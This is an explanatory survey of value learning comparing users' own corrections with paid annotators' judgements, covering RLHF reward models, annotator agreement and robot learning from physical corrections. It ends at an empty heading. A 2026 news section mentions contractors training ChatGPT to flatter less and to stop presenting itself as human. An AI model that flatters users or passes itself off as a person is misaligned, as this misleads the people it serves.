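# Learning human values from users' own corrections or from outside annotators

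## What counts as a user's correction, and what does an outside annotator do instead?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what it should aim for from evidence about people, instead of giving it a written aim. Most of this evidence comes from two groups. Users correct the system by stopping it, editing its work or objecting to its answers. Outside annotators, usually paid and following written guidelines, judge what it did for someone else. A developer can train on either kind of evidence, and the two can conflict over the same piece of work.

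A woman asks an AI assistant to write a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. The draft is decent, but she rewrites two sentences before sending it. In one, the father was "in a better place", but the colleague is not religious. The other was an offer of support "at this difficult time", which she replaces with a memory of the father mending her bicycle.

An outside annotator, a contractor who has never met the woman, sees the same request on a screen with two drafts and has to pick the better one. One draft is warm and includes the phrase "a better place", while the other leaves religion out and is a bit stiff. The contractor reasonably picks the warm one and moves on to the next task.

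Neither the woman nor the contractor gave a reason. But the rewrite includes two facts about the colleague and her father that the contractor couldn't have known. The contractor also compared two drafts, while the woman saw only one.

### Why infer values at all

Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that specifying the aims of a very capable machine by hand is difficult if not impossible. One example is a 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then build a machine that produces as many of them as it can. The machine would score highest by filling the world with cheap animatronic puppets that the system recognises as happy. Forbidding puppets would not help much, because the machine would still maximise the same count by the next best method available.

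The way out that Soares considers is the one engineers took with cats. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but a system can learn to do it from labelled examples. The examples can have holes too: a data set of happy people and suffering people might well contain no puppets, because nobody thought to put one in. (Soares had superintelligent machines in mind, but the condolence letter has the same trouble in miniature. Try writing the rule for a good one.)

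*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) formalises the standard aim of value learning. A person's value function V(o) gives how they would judge any outcome o if they encountered it, including outcomes they have never thought about. The person's behaviour reveals V, and the machine uses that behaviour to build an estimate, V′. This description doesn't specify whose behaviour the machine should learn from, or which kind.

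### Who judges, and in what form

The woman and the contractor differ in two ways that are easy to run together. It is her letter and not the contractor's. And she changed the text, while the contractor ranked it. Either difference can occur without the other:

| | Correction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **The person affected** | The woman rewrites two sentences of her letter | The woman presses thumbs-down and closes the window |
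| **An outsider** | A contractor rewrites the draft to fit the developer's guidelines | A contractor picks the better of two drafts |

A correction is a change that a person makes or demands to what a system is doing or has produced. A first-person judgement comes from the person whose request, values or feelings are at issue, and a third-party judgement comes from anyone else. External annotation is the bottom row of the table. The woman's edit and the contractor's pick differ in both the judge and the form of the feedback, so comparing them cannot show which of the two made the difference.

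Some arrangements fit more than one row. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers type their own requests, read two answers and choose one to continue the conversation with. The crowdworkers were therefore both paid annotators and users. If a crowdworker wanted help with a recipe, their choice was a first-person rating, but if they asked about it only to get through the shift, they hardly had an aim for the answer to serve.

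### The forms of a correction and what they cost

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as a change, Δξ, that a person makes to a stretch of behaviour, ξ, such as a robot's path or a draft. The learner takes this to mean that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ, so every correction implies a comparison. A contractor who picks between two drafts also ranks one version above another, but the machine wrote both.

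The effort of making that comparison varies a good deal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback by, among other things, whether people mean to evaluate or to instruct, and whether they volunteer a judgement or answer a query. Volunteering takes more attention, because the person also has to notice when a judgement is needed. Physical intervention is the clearest example. Someone who pushes a robot's arm off its path, or stops it, must be there and watching, though they don't have to say anything. Editing takes the most thought, because the user has to imagine a better version and then produce it.

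A user can object in one sentence ("too formal, she'd hate this") and leave the rewriting to the machine. The developer then has to interpret the objection; Metz and colleagues give the crude example of a sentiment classifier that scores a remark as −1, 0 or +1. Such replies are a form of implicit feedback, meaning evidence of approval or disapproval in what users do or say next, without being asked for a rating. Users can also undo a change with a keystroke, which indicates that the earlier state was better but not what would be better still.

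A thumbs-down takes just as little effort. It is a rating in form, since it doesn't specify a change, but people often count it as a correction because it comes from the user and expresses an objection.

Metz and colleagues point out that a learner can treat a user's silence as agreement when people are free to comment, and that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from someone who rarely clicks probably marks a very good or very bad answer. Treating silence as agreement is risky, because a woman who found a draft hopeless and wrote her letter by hand would also have given no feedback.

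### How an annotator's choice becomes training

Developers need separate methods to train on edits and replies. Outside judgements mostly enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, trained on human judgements, to score behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

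The researchers began with a pretrained language model and about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced four to nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

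The reward model has to turn those pairs into scores. It does so with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each answer a score r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

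If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the chance the reward model gave to the answer the contractor chose. A 73% chance for that answer gives a penalty of 0.31, and a 27% chance gives 1.31.

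This setup fits one scale of scores to everyone. If 60% of annotators are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4 points, the same as if every annotator had been mildly unsure. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average may be the wrong target, for instance when a text affects a minority group more than others.

In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person labels these answers. There is a brake, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write as

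R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the model gives to that answer after and before this stage. If the model has become ten times as likely to write y, the logarithm is 2.3 and the answer's score drops by 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model from moving toward kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores may be unreliable.

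### How far early annotators agreed

The modern line of work starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human judgments to train simulated robots and video game players. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and asked them to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and with 700 of them, simulated robots learned nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these much more consistently than absolute scores, and they allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. These were first-person ratings, because the researchers were judging the behavior they themselves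 wanted.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, proposed learning the reward function from the user's feedback. Researchers training language models turned to hired annotators instead. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers asked annotators from the labelling company Scale AI to choose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the annotators much less often.

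| Work | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, best of four | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| Same, sentiment task | Researchers with annotators | 38% |
| Same, summaries | Researchers with annotators | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Same | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
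| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Annotators who made the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Same | Annotators outside the training data, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dialogue | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

Guessing gets 25% in a choice of four and about 50% in a choice of two, so the rows can't be ranked directly against each other. Annotator management was part of what changed between 2019 and 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on performance. Anthropic's team skipped the usual filtering for agreement and picked crowdworkers by how well they wrote. Some of its lower figure may be noise, and some may come from crowdworkers knowing better than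 the researchers what they had wanted from their own requests, but the published figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

Later teams found that agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69% and 66.5% of the time, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall judgment. The *BeaverTails* (2023) team, which built a safety data set, discussed annotators' questions almost daily, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The annotators became more consistent, but they were converging on the researchers' idea of harm. These agreement rates don't measure whether a user would have judged the same things harmful.

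### Annotation in 2026

The work has since grown into an industry. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The summary is the contractor's guess, and the reported process doesn't include asking the user to confirm it. Some prompts also come with a summary of the user's "memories", which covers past uses of the chatbot and sometimes where the person lives.

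Besides guessing what users want, the contractors train ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human, according to internal documents that Cox saw. Few users would think to request either change. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

Nieman Lab describes a case similar to the condolence letter. A contractor on the platform Outlier, where most projects paid 17 to 20 dollars an hour, rates real anonymised chats against a rubric. For a stranger's cover letter, the contractor checks that it covers the experience named in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. A letter could pass all three checks and still misdescribe the applicant. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people doing such work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

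Some outside annotators use AI to do the judging for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors had lost their jobs for this on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Reviewers who check other contractors' work have internal instructions to look at the overall pattern, to avoid AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and never to tell a suspect what gave them away. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Developers sometimes choose to use a language model as the judge (an LLM judge), but here they were paying for human judgement and, in an unknown share of cases, getting LLM judgements that weren't labelled as such.

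Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices pull a reward model's predicted probabilities toward 50%, which the 2017 method already allowed for, while deliberate reversals push its scores in the wrong direction. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which is probably right for one person.

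### Criteria for comparing users with annotators

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers but calls it unclear how to collect feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially on subjective matters. Part of the difficulty is that "better feedback" can mean several things.

The woman with the letter has the advantage of knowing her own aims. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to infer what each prompt's writer intended and to skip very unclear prompts, and they acknowledged that annotators could infer the wrong intention. An outside annotator can be more competent to judge the answer, however. Someone who asks a legal question usually cannot grade the answer, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate to attorneys. But outsiders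 can also judge poorly, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

Users and annotators also have different incentives. The woman faces the consequences of her letter, while a contractor has to get through the queue. The developer's customers have their own incentives too. Ouyang and colleagues mention a business that wants its users to stay on the platform as long as possible, whatever the users want.

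Users correct only what they notice and care to fix, whereas a developer can ask annotators to test any behavior. Anthropic had crowdworkers try to elicit harmful answers from its models, and collected 42,000 comparisons that way in its first data set alone. A user who wanted a harmful answer would probably not have objected to it. But annotators are few, and InstructGPT's 40 or so were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, a narrow sample of the people who would use the model.

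A correction costs the developer almost nothing because the user does the work. Annotation is expensive enough that most of InstructGPT's comparisons have a label from only one of its about 40 contractors, with no second label to check it against.

Annotators can better guess what a person wants when they see more of that person's life, but the person then has less privacy. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some of it on projects to personalise its AI. OpenAI filters personal details out of chats before contractors read them, and acknowledges that some get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points to a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that makes the company collecting the data responsible for telling users about such readers.

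Consistency is the criterion with the most quantitative evidence, nearly all of it about annotators. Users' own judgements can also shift from one occasion to the next. The form of the question can affect the answer even when the judge stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that preferences inferred from ratings disagree significantly with preferences inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

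## How can a system infer what someone values from a correction?

A correction implies that the person prefers the new version to the old one, but it doesn't explain why. The woman who took "a better place" out of her condolence letter may dislike religious phrases or clichés, or she may just think it wouldn't suit her colleague. To do better on the next letter, a system needs a rule for guessing from one change what the person cares about and how much.

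Researchers worked out most of the theory on search results and robot arms, because there they can describe each version with a short list of numbers. (Edits to prose are harder to describe that way and have methods of their own.)

### Better, but not the best

The basic model comes from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012). In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a search query, and presents an object y, such as a ranked list of pages. The user then returns a changed object, ȳ. The user has a utility U(x, y), a number for how good the object is for them, which the system never observes.

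The model assumes only that ȳ is an improvement on y, not that it is the best possible object, y*. Someone who clicks on the second and fourth search results has in effect moved those two to the top of the list, which improves the ranking but is unlikely to make it the best possible one.

The user's feedback is "α-informative" if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

The left side is how much the user improved the object, and the square bracket is how much it could have been improved. The fraction α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, each correction closes at least a fifth of the gap. The last term, ξ, is slack for mistakes. If the user makes the object worse in some round, a large enough ξ for that round keeps the inequality true. The definition therefore allows any feedback, but more slack weakens the final result.

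To learn from the feedback, the system describes each object by a list of features, φ(x, y), and treats the user's utility as a weighted sum of them, with unknown true weights w*. It keeps its own weights w, which start at zero, and presents whichever object scores highest under them. After each correction it updates:

new weights = old weights + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

The system adds the features of the corrected version to its weights and subtracts those of the original, so a feature's weight rises if the user increased that feature and falls if the user reduced it.

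Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on how badly this can go. Their measure is average regret: the gap in utility between the best object and the one the system presented, averaged over T rounds. It satisfies

average regret ≤ (1/αT) Σξ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

The term on the right accounts for the system starting without knowing what the user values. R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. This term shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many corrections halve it. The term with Σξ is the average slack divided by α, and it shrinks only if the user's mistakes become rarer. Because α divides both terms, the bound for a user who closes a tenth of the gap each time is five times the bound for one who closes half of it, if their slack is the same. The system doesn't need to know α to run the update.

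The proof first bounds the length of the weight vector w. The system showed y because y scored highest under its current weights, so ȳ can't have scored higher, and the update never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. Their length is therefore at most 2R√T after T rounds. The overlap between w and the true weights w* then equals the sum of the user's improvements. A vector of length 2R√T can't overlap with w* by more than 2R√T‖w*‖, so the total improvement can't exceed that amount either. Since each improvement is at least a fraction α of the gap (less the slack), the total gap is also bounded. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

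This approach depends on the corrections being improvements. One study tested this using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. The researchers moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For the rest it made no difference, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all. The pattern held even for students whose results the researchers had deliberately put in a worse order. Relevance rankings by five assessors determined which order was better, so the study shows that users' clicks agree with outsiders' judgements. For factual searches, those judgements are probably close enough to the users' own.

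### From clicks to pushes

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot arm carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug so high that a fall would break it, and a person nearby pushes the arm down. A standard controller treats the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way but returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence about what the robot should aim for.

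The person pushes at one moment, so the software first has to guess the whole path they had in mind. It does this by bending the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. If ξ_R is the robot's planned path and ξ_H the bent one, the model of the person is

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Here Φ adds up the features along a path and θ holds the person's weights, so people are likelier to push toward paths that score well by their own standards. The λ term makes large changes less likely, because pushing takes effort. After some approximations, the most probable weights come out as

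θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The α in this formula is a step size and is unrelated to the α in coactive learning. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that their update otherwise has the same form as the one in coactive learning, with the features of the original subtracted from those of the corrected version. They derived it from a probability model of the person, whereas Shivaswamy and Joachims were trying to prove a bound on regret. After the update, the robot plans a new path with the new weights and finishes its current task.

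*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a later journal version, reports the user study in more detail. Ten people worked with a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above the table, or over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, they used less force and spent less time correcting it. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for an arm that only gave way when pushed. They didn't find the learning arm any more predictable, though, and one said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

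The researchers had no way to look up what each participant privately wanted, so they chose the right path themselves, showed it to the participants and asked them to get the arm to follow it. The participants were correcting toward the researchers' goal rather than their own preferences. The study shows that the update can recover a goal from pushes, but it doesn't show how well the update works when the person has never had to spell out the goal.

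### One push, two features

An invented example shows where the update goes wrong. A robot scores its paths on how low it carries a cup and how far it keeps the cup from the person, with each feature measured from 0 to 1. The starting weights are (0.5, 0.5). It also scores short paths higher, using a fixed weight, which is why it doesn't carry the cup low to begin with. Its planned path has features (0.2, 0.6), so the cup is high and a fair distance from the person.

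The person wants the cup lower and pulls the arm down. People tend to pull things toward themselves, so the cup also comes a little closer, and the corrected path has features (0.7, 0.5). With a step size of 1, the update is

(0.5, 0.5) + (0.7, 0.5) − (0.2, 0.6) = (1.0, 0.4)

The correction rightly increased the robot's weight on carrying the cup low, but it also reduced the weight on keeping its distance, which the person never intended. Suppose the robot next chooses between two equally long paths, one with features (0.6, 0.85) and the other, lower but much closer to the person, with (0.8, 0.4). Under the new weights they score 0.94 and 0.96, so the robot takes the closer path. Had the distance weight stayed at 0.5, they would have scored 1.025 and 1.0, and the robot would have kept away. If the same unintended change happened in five corrections, the distance weight would fall to zero.

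To fix this, the same team proposed in 2018 that the robot update one feature's weight at a time. The robot assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, lowness changed by 0.5 and distance by 0.1, so only the weight on lowness changes and the weights become (1.0, 0.5). The person can still correct another feature with the next push. The method also needs the features to be on comparable scales, so that the robot can tell which one changed most.

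Losey and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated person who, much as in the example, tended to accidentally pull the cup toward their own body. The simulated person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all its weights, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two rules did equally well with a simulated person who made no slips.

Results with twelve real people were more mixed. When the robot had both the tilt of the cup and its height above the table wrong, updating one feature at a time gave clearly better final weights. When only the height was wrong, the rule better protected the tilt weight, which had been right from the start, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately. This was probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the rule then attributed the whole push to the tilt. In both tasks, the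 robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction and people felt they had less to undo, but their corrections took no less time or force. So the rule is useful mainly when several things need fixing, which Losey and colleagues expect to be the case in most real tasks.

Neither rule accounts for how one push relates to the next. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this gap. If someone pulls the cup down, notices that it has come too close and pushes it away, the second correction fixes a problem the first one caused. A robot that handles the two separately treats the second as new evidence about how far away the person wants the cup.

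### What the moment of a correction adds

These updates compare what the robot planned with what the person made it do, but they ignore the timing of the correction. Someone who lets the robot's arm travel most of the way before grabbing it probably found the early part of the motion tolerable.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when a person would correct a robot, using features of the robot's motion such as its progress toward the goal and how easily an onlooker could tell where it was heading. They then used these predictions to infer the goal. When a correction occurs at a moment that is likely under one goal and unlikely under another, the first goal becomes more probable. Timing helped at the very start of a correction, when only the direction of the first push was known. It added little once the person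 had let go of the arm, because the place where they let go already gives most of the available information about the goal.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned both the timing and the content of corrections into comparisons. They used 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction comes with three stretches of motion: what the arm did before the person stepped in, what it would have done next, and what the person made it do instead.

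The last two give preference pairs directly, since the person's version should be preferred to the plan it replaced. Wang and Fitzgerald compared the two versions either as whole paths or at 30 matching points. For the motion before the intervention, they had to guess how the person watching judged it. One hypothesis was that the person sees the motion getting steadily worse until they intervene, so each moment is preferred to the one after it. The other was that the motion seems to improve for a while, peaks and then declines.

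A neural network then learned a value function that ranks these pairs correctly. The formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model that developers use on annotators' choices, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A correction therefore provides the same kind of data as an annotator's choice between two drafts, except that one correction yields dozens of pairs.

Nobody can look up a person's true value function, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned ones on two stand-in tasks. One was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, out of about 2,500 spots on the work surface. The error measure, KL divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities match a target centred on the right spot. The other task was to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The runs in which they chose their settings gave these errors:

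| Preference pairs built from | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| After the intervention, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Before the intervention, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before the intervention, peak and then decline | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

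How people made corrections was more useful for inferring what they want, while the timing of their corrections better predicted when they would step in. A combination of the point-by-point and steady-decline versions did well at both tasks, though it wasn't significantly better than the best single version at either. It also worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the order of the learned values made forecasts worse for five of the six methods compared, so the build-up to a correction seems to carry information.

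The forecasting test was easier than real deployment because the model received the true goal and all 876 runs contained a correction. The model only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. The study also uses "value" narrowly, to mean knowing where an object belongs. Most importantly, Wang and Fitzgerald did not retrain a robot on the learned values. They leave it to future work to test whether a robot that used them would need fewer corrections.

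### When the right feature is missing

So far the robot's list of features has included whatever the person cared about. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes what happens when a feature is missing. A person pushes the arm to one side so that the coffee won't pass over a laptop. If the robot has no feature for distance to objects, it attributes the push to some other feature.

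The robot carrying the cup represents only how low the cup is and how far it is from the person. Suppose the person pushes the cup away from the laptop, which doesn't change its height but brings it 0.3 closer to them. The robot then lowers its distance weight by 0.3. It wrongly infers that the person cares less about keeping the cup at a distance, and it learns nothing about the laptop. Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't help, because that feature is distance. This problem is called misspecification, which means that the learner's features cannot express what the person cares about.

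Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. A robot can spread its bets over thousands of possible weights and still have no option that mentions laptops. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that the robot should also estimate whether any of its hypotheses explains the correction. Their model of the person is

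P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push under θ)

β describes how well the person's behaviour fits the weights θ. At β = 0 their pushes are effectively random, and as β grows they come closer to the best actions under θ. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it along with the weights. If some set of weights explains a push well, the estimate is high and the robot learns as usual. The robot should learn little from a push that looks random under every set of weights, because the estimate is then low. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), reported that this reduced unintended learning in an in-person study with a robot arm.

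The method stops the robot from learning something false, but the robot still has no feature for the laptop, so the person will have to push again. The method can also miss the problem. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the wrong feature and attribute the rest to a shaky hand. This will happen more often as the robot's list of features grows. For example, the push that brought the cup 0.3 closer makes sense if the person likes having the cup nearby. Only further corrections can expose the mistake. If the laptop is on the other side the next day, the same concern about the laptop produces a push that moves the cup 0.3 further away, and no single weight on distance can explain both pushes.

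*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) uses this kind of contradiction to decide when to ask the user for an explanation. The system learns from improved versions, as in coactive learning, and after each one it checks whether any set of weights ranks every improved version so far above the one it replaced. If none does, it asks the user why the latest version is better. A user who swapped Central Park for a museum in a travel plan might answer that they prefer indoor activities in winter. The system adds that preference as a new feature, with a starting weight of zero, and continues learning.

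The regret bound for this method is

average regret ≤ (1/αT) Σ(ξ + η) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

The only new term in the bound is η, the part of each improvement that comes from features the system doesn't have yet. It is in the same sum as ξ, the user's mistakes, so a missing feature counts in the same way as a user's error. A real user's mistakes can also produce contradictions when no feature is missing, and the system might then ask why in every round. Teso and colleagues didn't see this happen, but their users were simulated. They also tried a more elaborate test to tell mistakes from missing features, but it didn't help.

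A robot can also ask a more specific question. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a related problem, where the robot has the right feature but the person's teaching gives too little information about it. They work with demonstrations, where a person guides the arm through the whole task. If the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell from the data whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

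Their software looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names the most likely candidate in a stock sentence ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop"), and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it calculates the feature weights, it relies on each set of demonstrations mainly for the features the person was probably paying attention to.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They also tried two alternatives, a plain request for more demonstrations and a request made after the robot had shown what it would do. The learned weights improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and got slightly worse under both alternatives. Most of that gain seems to come from how the software weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the learned weights got slightly worse even when the robot named the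 feature (−0.017), and when the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature did change what people attended to, and it justifies the weighting, because otherwise the robot can't know which feature they had in mind. But it didn't make the task feel easier, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

The study also tested the method under favorable conditions, since the robot always named the right feature. In the simulations with distracting objects, a language model first removed the features that a typical person wouldn't care about. This avoids pointless questions, but the system might never ask about a person's unusual concern.

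In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person corrects a robot by moving the objects around it instead of the robot itself. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table's edge, and any of these changes could have been the reason for the correction. The system instead replays the robot's original motion in extended reality while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop out of the way, the correction must be about the laptop. People can also express preferences that they couldn't convey by pushing the arm, such as not wanting an open cup next to a laptop.

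In Ngui and colleagues' clearest test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When the four models they compared learned from corrections to the robot's path, none could identify which object mattered, and all learned to avoid both. When the models learned from edits to the scene, one came close to the right answer, two marked far too wide an area as off limits, and the fourth, an older method, couldn't connect the problem to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether ordinary people would find it natural to move the laptop when the robot is at fault. They also wrote the list of object attributes (open, fragile, hot and so on) by hand. If a concern isn't on that list, such as the vase having belonged to someone's grandmother, this system would be as misspecified as the others.

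### What it means when nobody corrects

Most of the time, people don't correct anything. They may approve, may not have noticed the problem, or may have decided that correcting it wasn't worth the effort. Some also let a failure pass out of politeness. Annotators usually do give feedback, because a contractor comparing two drafts has to pick one.

The simplest policy is to learn nothing when the person makes no correction. In the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, if the person doesn't push, the corrected path equals the planned path, so the difference is zero and the weights don't change. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) reach the same result but interpret the lack of correction more optimistically. They assume that an uncorrected action was "good enough", so the learner incurs no loss.

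A robot that learns from a person's objections stops improving when the person stops objecting. Schmittle and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive through three homes, with programmed teachers who objected only when a mistake exceeded a set size. In one home, every form of feedback brought the car close to what the teacher wanted. In the other two, its performance levelled off well short of that. The researchers attributed this to teachers who weren't picky enough for the task.

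The regret bound for coactive learning leads to the same conclusion. If a user leaves a flawed object alone, the improvement is zero, and the inequality holds only with a slack of α times the gap. The bound divides the slack by α, which gives back the whole gap. So the bound doesn't limit regret from rounds where the user accepts a flawed object, and it doesn't limit regret at all if the user never corrects anything.

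Other learners treat silence as approval. Wang and colleagues describe work by Spencer and others that treats the moment of intervention as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so everything before it counts as acceptable. Silence is better evidence of approval when the person is watching. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that half of a robot's paths are fine and half are bad, and that people leave a fine path alone 95% of the time. If a person who watches closely corrects 60% of the bad paths, their silence raises the probability that a path was fine from 50% to about 70%. If a person who is reading a book corrects only 15% of them, their silence raises it to only about 53%. More silence doesn't necessarily help, because the reasons for it tend to persist. If someone sleeps through ten of the robot's trips, their silence is no more informative than if they had slept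 through one.

How readily people step in also depends on what they think of the robot. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A person could therefore correct a path one day but not another, even if what they want from the robot hasn't changed.

Effort is easier to allow for in principle. The model of Bajcsy and colleagues already includes a penalty for the effort of pushing, so a person in that model would tolerate any flaw that bothers them less than the effort of fixing it. If the person didn't push, the robot could then infer a limit on how bad the path was. But their update drops the effort term because it doesn't depend on the weights, and using it would require knowing how much effort a particular person is willing to make. A robot could instead occasionally ask the person to rate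 a path, though someone unwilling to make the effort to push the arm may not answer either.

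## How are language models trained on users' edits and replies?

The update rules for robots require a list of features, and nobody has such a list for writing such as a condolence letter. Researchers who work with language models therefore either have a model interpret the user's correction or train directly on the words the user wrote.

### Writing down what the user seems to prefer

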